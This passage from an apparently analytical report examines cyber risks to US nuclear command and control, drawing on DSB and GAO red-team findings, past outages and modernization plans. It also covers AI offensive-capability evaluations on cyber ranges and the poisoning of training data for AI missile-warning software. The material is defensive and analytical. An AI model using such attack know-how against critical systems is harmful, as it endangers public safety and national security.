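The Defense Science Board returned to the subject four years later in *Task Force on Cyber Deterrence* (2017), for which a new group spent two years studying how to deter cyberattacks on the United States. Its members did not test nuclear systems, but their recommendations suggest that they thought existing tests were inadequate.

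The board asked the defense secretary to set up a permanent red team under the National Security Agency. The team would imitate Russia and China and attack the nuclear, long-range conventional and offensive cyber forces by every available route, including suppliers and insiders. It was modeled on the Navy's long-running program to find out how an enemy might detect its missile submarines. That program looks for threats that are technically possible as well as those that intelligence has already seen. The board insisted that the red team be independent of whoever ran the system it was attacking.

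The Defense Science Board accepted that the Pentagon could not protect everything. It proposed a "thin line" of forces that would keep working after even the most sophisticated cyberattack, so that the United States could always retaliate. The line was to include conventional weapons because, the board warned, a president might have to decide on nuclear use unnecessarily early if only the nuclear forces could be relied on to survive. The board also advised against connecting new nuclear systems to networks by default.

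### What happened when test teams attacked weapons

The most detailed public test results come from *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's auditors read the Pentagon's own reports on attacks by its test teams between 2012 and 2017 and interviewed officials from nine major weapons programs. Nearly all the major programs that went through operational testing in those years had flaws that an enemy could use to stop the weapon from carrying out its mission.

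The attacks were often easy. On one system, a team of two people got in within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third made users' screens display a message telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Some programs did better, including one that kept out remote attackers but not people with physical access.

Program officials already knew about some of the flaws. In one case they had corrected only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same flaws again to take control. The officials said they had a solution but nobody had put it in place, and they blamed a contractor.

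For nuclear command, how quickly the testers broke in may matter less than whether operators noticed them. One test official told GAO that it hardly matters whether a password takes hours or days to break, because a determined enemy can spend months or years trying. One team worked for several weeks without being detected. Another was deliberately "noisy" and also went undetected. On one system the intrusion alarm worked but was always red, so people had stopped paying attention to it.

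In another test, the team rebooted a system to imitate a disabling attack. The operators did not suspect an attack, because unexplained crashes were normal for that system. Their error was the opposite of the usual worry, which is that operators will mistake a fault for a cyberattack. Operators used to crashes in peacetime might react less calmly to one in a nuclear crisis.

Program officials objected that the tests were unrealistic because the testers received more information and access than an enemy would have. Test organizations and the National Security Agency disagreed, saying that real attackers have more time and money, and that the extra access helps a short test simulate a long campaign. Most assessments lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with its system. Testers generally did not examine industrial control systems, and the tests the auditors reviewed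 did not cover counterfeit parts. In one case, testers could not test the contractor's corporate network, although the weapon used it.

GAO kept the weapons' names secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them was nuclear. The systems were still in development, and their builders may have fixed some flaws before delivery. The results probably have little bearing on the old hardwired parts of the nuclear network, but they are more relevant to the replacements, which the same department is buying.

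The auditors also learned that some systems were not tested because officials feared tests would interfere with operations. A nuclear command network must always be ready, so this concern probably limits testing there more than almost anywhere else.

### Fifty missiles out of contact

On October 23, 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact for nearly an hour with an entire squadron of 50 nuclear-armed missiles, a ninth of the country's ICBMs at the time. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer attribute the outage to a computer hardware failure.

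Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and prominent advocate of reducing nuclear risks, gave more detail about the outage in a 2017 *New York Times* article, *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked*. The crews, he wrote, could not have fired the missiles on the president's order or seen whether someone else was trying to launch them. White House officials thought hackers might have got in. The Air Force soon traced the outage to an incorrectly installed circuit card in an underground computer.

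That month, an administration official told *The Atlantic* that the president's ability to use the force had not decreased. This is compatible with Blair's account if the official counted the airborne command post as a backup. The submarines, the bombers and the other 400 ICBMs were unaffected.

In the 2010 outage, a single misplaced card affected all 50 of the squadron's missiles, even though its five launch crews are meant to back each other up. The outage lasted longer than the half hour or so that a Russian missile needs to reach the United States. If it had begun during an attack, the crews might not have regained contact before the warheads landed. The cause was an equipment fault, so the case does not show that an intruder could have produced the same outage.

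The October 2010 fault also shows that people can suspect an intruder before engineers have found a cause. No crisis was under way, so officials had time to wait. If the same fault had occurred during a confrontation with Russia, they would have had to judge whether it was the first move of an attack.

According to Blair, President Barack Obama was not satisfied with the explanation and ordered investigators to look for similar weaknesses. They found that the missile silos had internet connections through which hackers could have shut down the missiles' guidance systems, which would have taken days or weeks to repair. If this is right, it appears to conflict with Kehler's description of hardwired links in 2013, although the military could have removed the connections by then, and Kehler said only that "many" of the systems were hardwired. Blair relied on officials involved in the investigation,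 and the government has not published its findings.

### A back door in the submarine broadcast

Blair also described a 1990s Pentagon investigation that found an unprotected electronic back door into the Navy's broadcast network for missile submarines. Outsiders might have been able to use it to take control of shore transmitters, including the very-low-frequency station at Cutler, Maine, which sends orders to submarines in the Atlantic. They could then have tried to send a forged launch order.

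Control of a transmitter would not have been enough to start a war, because a forged launch order would still have needed valid codes. But the Navy evidently did not want to depend on the codes alone. According to Blair, it changed its procedures and retrained crews so that they would not act on an unexpected launch order unless they could verify it through a second source.

The change illustrates the conflict between "always" and "never". A second source makes a forged order much less likely to succeed, but it also gives an enemy a new way to stop a real one, since jamming or destroying that source could leave the crew waiting.

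Blair said he learned of the case from interviews with military officials. No public document confirms the details, and nobody has claimed that an intruder ever used the back door. Still, it is the most serious cyber weakness in nuclear command and control that anyone has described publicly, and it was discovered through a deliberate search.

### Warheads and their factories

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, builds and maintains American warheads through contractors. GAO also examined how well the agency knew its own digital equipment. HSToday's summary of the results, *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*, reports that after several years of work, NNSA was still trying to list the systems that might have flaws.

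The factories are the larger part of the task. NNSA estimated that its sites could contain hundreds of thousands of pieces of production and control equipment with computers inside. Each site was first to identify its most critical capability and assess one system or component from it as a learning exercise. Nobody could yet say how exposed the factories were, because nobody had a complete list of their equipment.

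NNSA officials told the auditors that today's warheads generally contain little information technology that is at risk, because the warheads are old. Warheads that enter the stockpile after 2030 may contain more, and their designers were still considering how to manage the risk. This assessment was the agency's own and was preliminary. NNSA had no estimate of how many computer systems are in the weapons or come into contact with them, and was still working on a formal definition of what to count.

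GAO's website likewise describes NNSA's work on cyber risks to particular weapons and manufacturing equipment as at an early stage. It adds that NNSA has not fully implemented a program it started in 2014 to guard against disloyal or careless insiders. Insiders can get around an air gap, so the unfinished program may matter as much as the missing inventory.

Someone might tamper with a component during production and leave the government unsure whether its weapons would work. That is a more realistic worry than an intruder detonating a warhead, which none of these findings suggests is possible.

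### Assessments that stay secret

Since December 2017, U.S. law has required something close to the recurring review that Kehler wanted. Under 10 U.S.C. 499, the heads of Strategic Command and Cyber Command must jointly assess at least once a year whether nuclear command and control could keep operating through a cyberattack by Russia, China or any other country or group they consider a threat.

Each commander must state how confident they are that the nuclear deterrent would work against a top-tier attacker, explain their method and the technical basis for their conclusions, and recommend remedies. The report goes first to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then to a Pentagon council that oversees the leadership's communications, then to the defense secretary, and finally to the defense committees of Congress. The council and the secretary can add comments.

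The assessment answers much of the criticism from 2013 because it covers the whole command system, considers the most capable attackers and happens every year. But one of the commanders making the assessment runs the system, and the board had asked for testers independent of the owner. The law also does not require a public version, so outsiders cannot see whether the commanders' confidence has risen or fallen. The requirement ends on December 31, 2027, unless Congress extends it.

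The same section of the law also provides for a quarterly briefing to the armed services committees on enemy capabilities. When the military designs a weapon, it makes assumptions about what enemies can do. If intelligence shows that an enemy can do more than it assumed, the Pentagon has to tell the committees and assess what this means for the weapon.

On January 12, 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general announced an audit of cybersecurity in the nuclear command system (NC3). The auditors will assess how effectively the department has acted to reduce cybersecurity risks to "high-risk" NC3 systems, though they may change that objective during the audit (Department of War Office of Inspector General, *Audit of Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Cybersecurity*, 2026).

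Auditors who examine risk reduction can find out whether officials fixed known flaws, but they are less likely than testers who attack the network to discover new ones. GAO's example, in which officials had fixed one of 20 known flaws, suggests that repairs are worth checking. Fail-safe reviews are separate and search more broadly for ways that nuclear weapons could be used by mistake or without authorization.

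### Britain and other states

Britain's government has published far less than the American government. British submarines carry Trident missiles from a pool shared with the United States, so a flaw in the missile could affect both countries. Kehler also told the Senate in 2013 that Britain was looking to "piggyback" on the American program for new missile submarines. The British command network is separate, and the American audits do not cover it.

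The 2013 American study prompted questions in London. In 2015 Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, called on the government to assure Parliament that it had assessed the Trident system end to end against a top-tier attacker. Officials have generally answered that a submarine on patrol is not connected to the internet.

*Hacking UK Trident* (2017), a paper by Stanislav Abaimov and Paul Ingram for the British American Security Information Council, a think tank, argued that malware could infect Britain's Trident submarines even though they are cut off from outside networks at sea. It could come aboard earlier, during construction, maintenance or software updates, and then lie dormant. Abaimov and Ingram had no access to the submarines, so they could show that such routes exist in principle but not whether British security measures block them.

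Little is publicly known about Russian and Chinese systems beyond what outsiders infer. At the 2013 Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, Senator Bill Nelson asked whether those countries could stop a cyberattack from launching one of their missiles. "I do not know", Kehler answered. He added that years of contact had shown the Russians to be very careful about nuclear command and control, and that the United States would like similar talks with China. The chairman promised to ask the intelligence agencies. Nelson then asked about Britain and France, but the transcript contains no answer.

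Kehler credited the Russians with being careful about nuclear command, but that kind of care mainly guards against rogue officers and accidents and may not extend to computer security. The United States was careful in the same way, yet by Blair's account there was still a back door into its submarine broadcast.

Other countries lack public audits, so the United States appears to have the most problems when it may only be testing its systems and reporting the failures more than others do.

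### What unclassified evidence cannot settle

The public record cannot show whether an intruder is inside a nuclear command network now. No cyberattack on nuclear weapons systems has been disclosed, which could mean that the defenses work, that governments have kept an attack secret, or that they never noticed one. The Defense Science Board described a Soviet operation, begun in the late 1970s, in which spies altered 16 electric typewriters at American diplomatic missions to send every keystroke to Soviet intelligence. The United States learned of it only through a tip from a foreign intelligence service.

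Outsiders also cannot turn these findings into a probability. The board looked for a measure of how secure a given system was and found none in use. Test teams report the flaws they found in the time they had, so the reported flaws are a minimum. Those flaws may since have been repaired, and new software may have introduced others.

Official statements of confidence are also hard to weigh because admitting weakness could itself do harm. The Defense Science Board wrote in 2017 that for the forces meant to deter an attack, even a "perception of vulnerability is dangerous and destabilizing". A commander who believed that would try to sound confident in an open hearing whether the secret assessments were good or bad. The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy described the command network as "assured and effective". Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer objected that this could be true only at a single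 point in time, and outsiders cannot verify whether it was true in 2018.

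## What digital modernization adds and removes

The United States is replacing much of the command network that these auditors and testers examined, on a scale it last attempted in the 1980s. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Modernization* (Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2020) reviewed budget requests for 46 programs related to nuclear weapons and found new or upgraded digital components in 41. Eleven included automation or machine learning (software that learns from examples). The count is six years old and omits many command-network projects that the budget did not list separately.

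### What replaces what

Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, who oversees nuclear matters on the Air Force staff, gave Congress a status report in April 2026 (Gebara 2026, in *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*). The dates below come from that report, the Congressional Research Service, Hays, and Dumbacher and Stoutland.

| Function | Existing system | Successor | Timing |
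| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch messages | SACCS, first fielded in 1963 | SACCS-Replacement | In phases |
| Land-based missiles | Minuteman III, 1970 | Sentinel | First missiles in the early 2030s |
| Missile-warning satellites | Space-Based Infrared System, 2011 | Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared, then many more satellites in lower orbits | Full first set by 2029, under the 2020 plan |
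| Hardened communications satellites | Advanced Extremely High Frequency, 2010 | Evolved Strategic Satcom | By the 2030s |
| Leaders' command aircraft | E-4B, 1970s | E-4C | Flight tests began in 2025 |
| Relay and missile-launch aircraft | E-6B, 1989 | E-130J and "Looking Glass-Next" | E-6B flies until fiscal 2038 |

The Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS), which carries launch orders from command centers to the forces, became famous for its 8-inch floppy disks. The Air Force replaced them with solid-state storage in June 2019 but kept the rest of the system. Cason's *3-D printing solves maintenance issue* describes how the squadron that runs SACCS keeps the old machines going until the replacement program takes over. A new system would end the dependence on parts that nobody makes any more. It is unclear how much of the new system will be networked, because officers declined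 to discuss it in 2019.

Sentinel will replace the Minuteman III missile along with its silos and much of its command equipment. Worn electronics have made Minuteman sites switch between main and backup power when they should not, and the Air Force planned an automatic switching unit to stop this. Sentinel is a much larger change, with a modular design that officials expect to adapt as threats change. But GAO reported in 2026 that the Air Force and its contractor had still not settled the software design or the measures they would use to track its development, so nobody can yet judge how secure the software will be.

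The existing missile-warning system is vulnerable because it relies on a few expensive satellites, which General John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, called "big, fat, juicy targets." Their successors will spread sensors over more satellites and several orbits, so losing one will matter less.

The new weakness is on the ground, in a processing system called FORGE that will take in data from many kinds of sensor, analyze it with machine learning and store it in the cloud. The president of the Raytheon unit working on it compared it to a smartphone, for which the Air Force, universities and small companies could write applications. Outside applications make FORGE easier to improve, but someone has to check every application and supplier. FORGE will also add to the traffic through the processing hubs, which Schneider considers the most dangerous place for false data.

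The communications satellites are changing in a similar way. In 2025 the Pentagon finished moving from the Milstar satellites of the 1980s to the current generation. Hays describes the next generation as modular and open, with room for AI that manages traffic and detects anomalies. Engineers should be able to replace one module without rebuilding the rest, which would make flaws easier to fix. They will also have to keep a bad module from affecting the others.

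The Air Force has said less about software on the aircraft. The E-4B is a modified Boeing 747 whose age makes it hard to maintain, and the E-4C that will replace it will have updated communications and mission systems. Replacing the E-6B is more complicated because the Navy and the Air Force will have to build compatible equipment for work that one aircraft does now. The Navy's E-130J will take over only the relay to submarines. The Pentagon gave the E-6B's other job, as an airborne command post, to the Air Force in November 2025, and planning was still at an early stage five months later.

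### How far age protected the old systems

Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, commander of the SACCS squadron, said in 2019, "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address." An IP address identifies a machine on the internet and similar networks. Rossi also told Insinna, in *The US nuclear forces’ Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system*, that the system was secure because of its age. The Washington Times (2019) reported that people considered it unhackable because it was older than the internet.

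This argument has some merit. An attacker cannot reach such a machine from a laptop abroad, and few people today know how a 1970s computer works. Hays agrees that old analog equipment is less exposed to some modern attacks.

But a system with no internet address can still be reached by physical means across an air gap. Insinna also found that the software wasn't old, because young Air Force programmers were constantly rewriting it, especially the programs that missile crews see on their screens. Every update brings new code into the isolated system. Officers also said they had recently made changes to improve speed or connectivity. The hardware wasn't obscure either, since SACCS ran on an IBM Series/1, a commercial computer whose design was never a military secret.

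Obscurity also makes a system harder for its defenders to maintain and protect. When a chip fails on a modern machine, technicians usually replace the whole board. On SACCS, they may spend hours at a microscope replacing a copper wire. The Air Force hired civilians for this work because airmen would need years of training to reach the same skill, and some of the civilians had more than ten years' experience. If a few of them left, the squadron would find it harder to repair a fault or to recognize that someone had caused it deliberately.

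Some replacement parts are also no longer made. When a supplier stopped making a small plastic cap for a warning light, the only official remedy was to replace the whole component for $7,187. The squadron bought a 3-D printer instead, and Cason reports that it planned to print other discontinued parts.

An aging missile force has the same problem on a larger scale. According to GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025), delays to Sentinel may force the Air Force to operate Minuteman III for another 25 years. Admiral Charles Richard, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2021 that there was "no more margin" for keeping it. Air Force officials now think it could last until 2050, but according to the Arms Control Association's *GAO: 'Feasible' to Operate Minuteman III Through 2050*, they are unsure about electronics such as diodes, resistors and capacitors, which could degrade too far. Test launches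 also use up scarce parts. Defense-Aerospace's *GAO report shows Minuteman III may remain in service until 2050* reports GAO's warning that testing less to save them would weaken the statistical evidence that the missiles work.

Some flaws in old equipment cannot be fixed with a software patch. Programmers can rewrite the code on a 1970s computer, but if the flaw is in a circuit that went out of production decades ago, engineers have to work around it or find a substitute.

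Old equipment probably makes a remote intrusion less likely. It also fails more often, and a failure can look like an intrusion, as it did to White House officials in 2010 when a faulty circuit card cut off communication with 50 missiles. In a crisis, the added risk of such a mistake could matter to a leader as much as the lower risk of intrusion.

Mixing old and new equipment may be riskier than using either alone. Hays sees the growing risk at the points where older systems connect to newer digital ones, because malware or false signals can enter there. Dumbacher and Stoutland note that engineers must upgrade old systems to work with new missiles, submarines and bombers, sometimes even when the old system will retire before the new weapon is fully in service. If Minuteman III does stay in service until 2050, the United States will run a mixed network for another quarter of a century.

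Borja and Ramana, writing for the American Physical Society, argue that modernization strains basic principles of secure computer design. A Chatham House study quoted by Government Executive (2018) warned that each new digital component may open a new route for attack. But an interviewee in the same article called connected weapons "more complicated" to secure rather than "difficult", because newer technology also brings tools for keeping a system running under attack, few of which are found in a machine from the 1970s.

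### A five-dollar part and a cloud

Modernization also changes who makes the equipment. The weapons laboratories review their own microelectronics rigorously, but commercial parts come from suppliers with looser quality control. Dumbacher and Stoutland give the example of the B61-12, a refurbished nuclear bomb and the first in its family with a digital interface. One of its commercial electrical components, of a kind that can cost $5, worked in every system test, but officials doubted that it would still work in 20 or 30 years. Dealing with the problem delayed the bomb by almost two years and added up to $700 million to its cost.

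Nobody had tampered with that part, but a saboteur would try to make an altered component that passed the same tests. The case therefore suggests how hard sabotage could be to find and how expensive to undo, even if it never caused or prevented a detonation.

Cloud storage can hold far more data than a single site, and keeping copies in several places lets the data survive the loss of one site. But the military then relies on the cloud operator's staff, software and access controls as well as its own. A military-only cloud would carry less of this risk than one shared with other customers.

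Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), who interviewed 32 experts for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, see this as part of a broad shift in which nuclear security is increasingly defined by software and tied to private companies. Governments operated fewer than 500 satellites in the 1990s, for instance, whereas SpaceX alone now has more than 8,000. Shaw and colleagues still want the United States to innovate more instead of rebuilding its Cold War systems, partly because commercial technology could make warnings more trustworthy. Dumbacher and Stoutland are more cautious and want each digital system to meet a clear standard of security and reliability before it joins the nuclear forces, even if that causes delays.

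### Why a repair can take years

A company can often patch a software flaw within days, but fixing one in a nuclear command system takes longer because the system has to be certified. Certification is a formal process meant to ensure that the system will do exactly what its designers intended, even during an attack, and that it works safely with everything connected to it, so a change to one part can mean testing many others. Replacement hardware also has to qualify for use in a nuclear environment, which takes more time.

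The network must also keep running during repairs. GAO points out that the Air Force must keep its missiles ready around the clock throughout the change from Minuteman III to Sentinel. The same constraint applies to smaller jobs, so technicians need a working backup before they switch anything off and a way to go back if the repair fails.

The Pentagon's certification rules are classified, so outsiders have to judge repair times from a few cases with known dates. In 2016 the Pentagon planned to update the storage, terminals and other parts of SACCS by the end of fiscal 2017, in September. It replaced the floppy disks 21 months after that. Fixing the B61-12's faulty part took almost two years. Neither was an emergency, and the military might install an urgent security fix much faster. Still, slow repairs become more dangerous if AI helps attackers find flaws sooner.

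Certification is also falling behind the new designs. It suits a closed system that engineers can test from end to end and then leave unchanged. The newer satellite networks combine military and commercial equipment and change often. Hays says the Pentagon is deploying such networks faster than anyone can work out how to certify them. He thinks a signal from the current, certified warning satellites might be enough to wake the president, but it is an open question what officers should do with a signal from a cheaper, uncertified one.

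Relaxing certification would allow quicker patches but also make it easier for a bad update to get in. A supplier's mistake could then do the same damage as an intruder.

### AI inside the network as a target

Some of the new equipment includes AI because people can't keep up with the data. The SACCS squadron handles more than 84 million messages a year. The Integrated Broadcast Service, which sends intelligence to military operators, was to grow to 100 million a day.

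In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes several uses of AI in missile warning. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude, so that operators would see fewer false tracks. Other software could compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of earlier ones, or detect a broken sensor, which might prevent some false alarms.

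These tools also give an intruder a new way to interfere, by corrupting the data used to train the software. No country has recorded a nuclear missile attack, so developers have to use data from test launches, space launches and simulations. An intruder who altered some of this data might train the software to overlook a certain kind of launch or report one that hasn't happened. Ordinary tests could miss the change if they did not include the affected cases. Hays describes a first-strike scenario in which the crisis follows months of cyberattacks, including attempts to poison AI training data.

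An attacker could also manipulate the data the software receives rather than the software itself. Hays is concerned about data that allies share, because AI may amplify an error when their reports conflict or when an enemy has altered one of them. People can fool conventional software too, but engineers can usually trace which rule produced a wrong answer. Tracing an error is much harder with machine learning, and there would be no time to do it during an attack.

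An officer with a few minutes to assess a warning may accept the software's output too readily because it has been right so often before. Shaw and colleagues add that people who rely heavily on AI can lose their own skills, and an officer who has lost them may be unable to check the output against the raw data. The general loss of trust that Schneider describes is just as possible. Operators would then have to work through large volumes of data by hand, in a crisis, with little recent practice.

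Agahi's warning about over-reliance on AI draws on an example from conventional war. The US military used AI to analyze intelligence and identify targets in Iran in 2026, and a strike on February 28 hit an elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people. Agahi treats this as a case of trusting AI assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. Officers assessing a missile warning would have far less time to check than people choosing targets usually do.

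Corrupted AI in nuclear planning software would give the president a bad option instead of a false alarm. Strategic Command uses a computer network to prepare nuclear strike plans, and Dumbacher and Stoutland report that the Air Force was upgrading it to quickly produce a wider range of target recommendations. The Pentagon had also sought software that would draft whole courses of action, but it had not awarded the contracts as of 2020.

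### What the Pentagon says it will use AI for

Officials have become more open to using AI in nuclear command. Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, once said nuclear command was the one area where he would "pause" before using AI. Budget requests from around the same time already included machine learning for parts of nuclear command. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making".

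Cotton also promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, repeating a 2022 policy. Congress said in the defense act for fiscal 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that an order is genuine and the requirement that humans carry it out.

The Pentagon rules out AI that decides on or carries out a launch but allows AI that helps people prepare the decision. The uncertain part is "informing" the decision, because an officer could approve a summary and satisfy the policy without seeing the data that the software left out. Shaw and colleagues began their study concerned that a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient, since AI can undermine the information that human relies on.

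*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reported in June that the Pentagon's nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although the department was bringing AI into cybersecurity for nuclear command. In September, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to identify threats.

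Maintenance is another permitted use. TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* reports that the Air Force is looking for an AI agent to combine Minuteman III data from about 60 disconnected systems, some of them local hard drives. Earlier attempts to centralize the data failed. The agent would not be involved in launching missiles and would start with controlled but unclassified material. It could help technicians find a design drawing for a part that nobody makes any more. But a spy could then find in one place data that is now spread across about 60 systems, and an intruder who could alter the records might mislead the people who repair the missiles.

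### Russia and China

Russia is further along with its replacements than the United States. Gebara cites Russia's claim in February 2024 that it had upgraded 95 percent of its nuclear forces. But that figure covers forces and doesn't show how much of the command network is digital, what the network connects to or how quickly Russia can repair it.

China is building much of its warning system for the first time as it moves toward being able to launch on warning. It probably has fewer decades-old machines to maintain, and less of whatever protection they offer. Both countries could run into the same problems with AI that the United States faces. These problems may be more pressing for China if its leaders share some Chinese writers' optimism that AI will tell real alarms from false ones, because a new system has no long record of false alarms to test that belief against.

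## What AI changes for attackers and defenders

Much of the skeptics' case is that breaking into a nuclear command network would take years of work by scarce experts. AI models can now do part of that work in hours, for defenders as well as attackers. But they speed up some stages of an intrusion far more than others, and an intruder has to complete every stage.

### Finding flaws and building exploits

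AI has made the most difference in finding software flaws and writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. The same family of models helped uncover 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, some of them up to 20 years old, according to Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public* (2026). Firefox's code is public and many people had already searched it, so secret military code, which fewer people have read, may well contain old flaws too.

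The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests new models, found that Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of its expert-level hacking exercises, each of which covers a single skill. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

The institute also rates models by how long a human expert would need for the tasks they can do. According to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which take eight to twelve hours, on every attempt. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend too. However,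 six long tasks are a small sample, and many of the human times are estimates.

Models succeed less often against real products. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, covers the search for zero-days (flaws unknown to those who could fix them) in real software and hardware. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved between 14 and 17 percent at each of these levels. Neither solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

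The newest models are OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, both from November 2026. OpenAI puts GPT-6.2 Astra at its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets given only a general goal.

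Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 share the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards against misuse. Organizations must apply for access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Moving through a network

An intruder who has broken into one computer usually still has to reach the target machine. Evaluators test this step on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks.

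One of the institute's ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take human experts about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The Decoder reports that the model completed 22 steps on average but took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on this range and 3 of 10 on a second range that no model had solved before. Both ranges were small and undefended, and the model started with access to the network.

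In December 2026 the institute published results from a harder range called Zero Energy. It had stronger security controls, and nobody had planted a route in for the models to find, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute spent five months building the range with a security firm, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defense agency, reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

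| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen on its ranges before. Its chief executive wrote that his staff had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

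The test was still easier than a real attack in several ways. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Zero Energy also imitates a company with computers and programs like those at many other companies. Models are trained on a great deal of text about such equipment, but probably on very little about the computers that carry launch orders.

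### Staying hidden

Published tests give the least evidence about stealth, because most had no defenders to hide from. Irregular's set of 22 short challenges does include evasion as one of its three subjects. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once. The AI Security Institute said earlier in 2026 that it was adding active defenses to its tests.

Someone who wants to disable a nuclear command network in a future war may have to stay hidden for years, through updates, inspections and equipment replacement, whereas a thief stealing a company's files may need only a few hours. An AI agent that tries hundreds of approaches in a night leaves more traces than a patient human does, unless its operators slow it down and lose some of the advantage of using it. But even a deliberately noisy intruder can go unnoticed, as one of the Pentagon test teams in GAO's report did. AI could help defenders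 detect intruders by reading logs that no human has time to read.

### Where AI helps less

An AI model can help an attacker choose a supplier to target or write a convincing message to an employee, but attacks that require physical access still need a person to carry a device into a building or tamper with a component on its way to a base.

An air gap creates a further difficulty for AI in particular because the strongest models run in large data centers. An agent that depends on one of these models would lose contact with it after crossing the gap, so the attacker would have to send in a finished program or a much smaller model that could run on the machines already there. Either would have to handle unexpected conditions without outside help.

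Attackers also cannot easily use computing power to make up for not knowing a secret design. A model can work out a lot from stolen documents, or from a commercial product that shares parts with the target, but it cannot examine code it does not have. Attackers face the same problem with the habits of the people in the system, such as which backup a crew uses when a screen goes blank.

The same lack of knowledge limits rehearsal. AI could quickly build a simulated network and attack it thousands of times, which would expose many mistakes. But a simulation built on wrong guesses would give wrong answers. Espionage could correct some of the guesses, so AI helps most where an attacker already has good intelligence. Even then, the attacker cannot try a method on the real network without risking discovery.

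### What the hardest step does to the odds

An example with invented figures shows why the unequal speed-up matters. Suppose an intrusion has five steps, all of which must succeed, and success at one does not change the chance of success at the others. The chance that the whole intrusion succeeds is then the five separate chances multiplied together.

| Chance at each step | Chance of completing all five |
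| --- | --- |
| All five at 50% | 3% |
| All five at 80% | 33% |
| Four at 80%, one at 5% | 2% |
| Four at 100%, one at 5% | 5% |

If an attack takes five steps, raising the chance of success at each step from 50 to 80 percent makes the whole attack about ten times as likely to succeed. If one step stays at 5 percent because it needs physical access, the overall chance of success falls to 2 percent. Even an AI that performed the other four steps perfectly could not raise it above 5 percent.

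AI still helps an attacker who faces such a bottleneck. Without it, each of the other four steps would have a 50 percent chance of success and the physical step 5 percent, for a total of 0.3 percent. AI raises the total to 2 percent, a more than sixfold increase. If the attacker also recruits an insider who raises the physical step from 5 to 50 percent, the total rises to 20 percent. Better AI may therefore make insiders and corrupted suppliers more valuable to foreign intelligence services, and guarding against them more important.

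The results on "The Last Ones" follow a similar pattern. If its 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need about a 96 percent chance of succeeding at each step to finish 3 times in 10, and about 98 percent to finish 6 times in 10. A gain of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the rate of complete success. This is one reason models can go from failing a range to solving it every time within one or two generations.

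The steps of a real attack are not independent, and attackers can try again. Ten separate attempts, each with a 3 percent chance of success, would give about a 27 percent chance of at least one success. A failed attempt on a simulated company network has little consequence for the attacker. On a nuclear command network, it may alert the owner, who can then close the route and may conclude that an attack is coming.

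### The June 2026 test on classified systems

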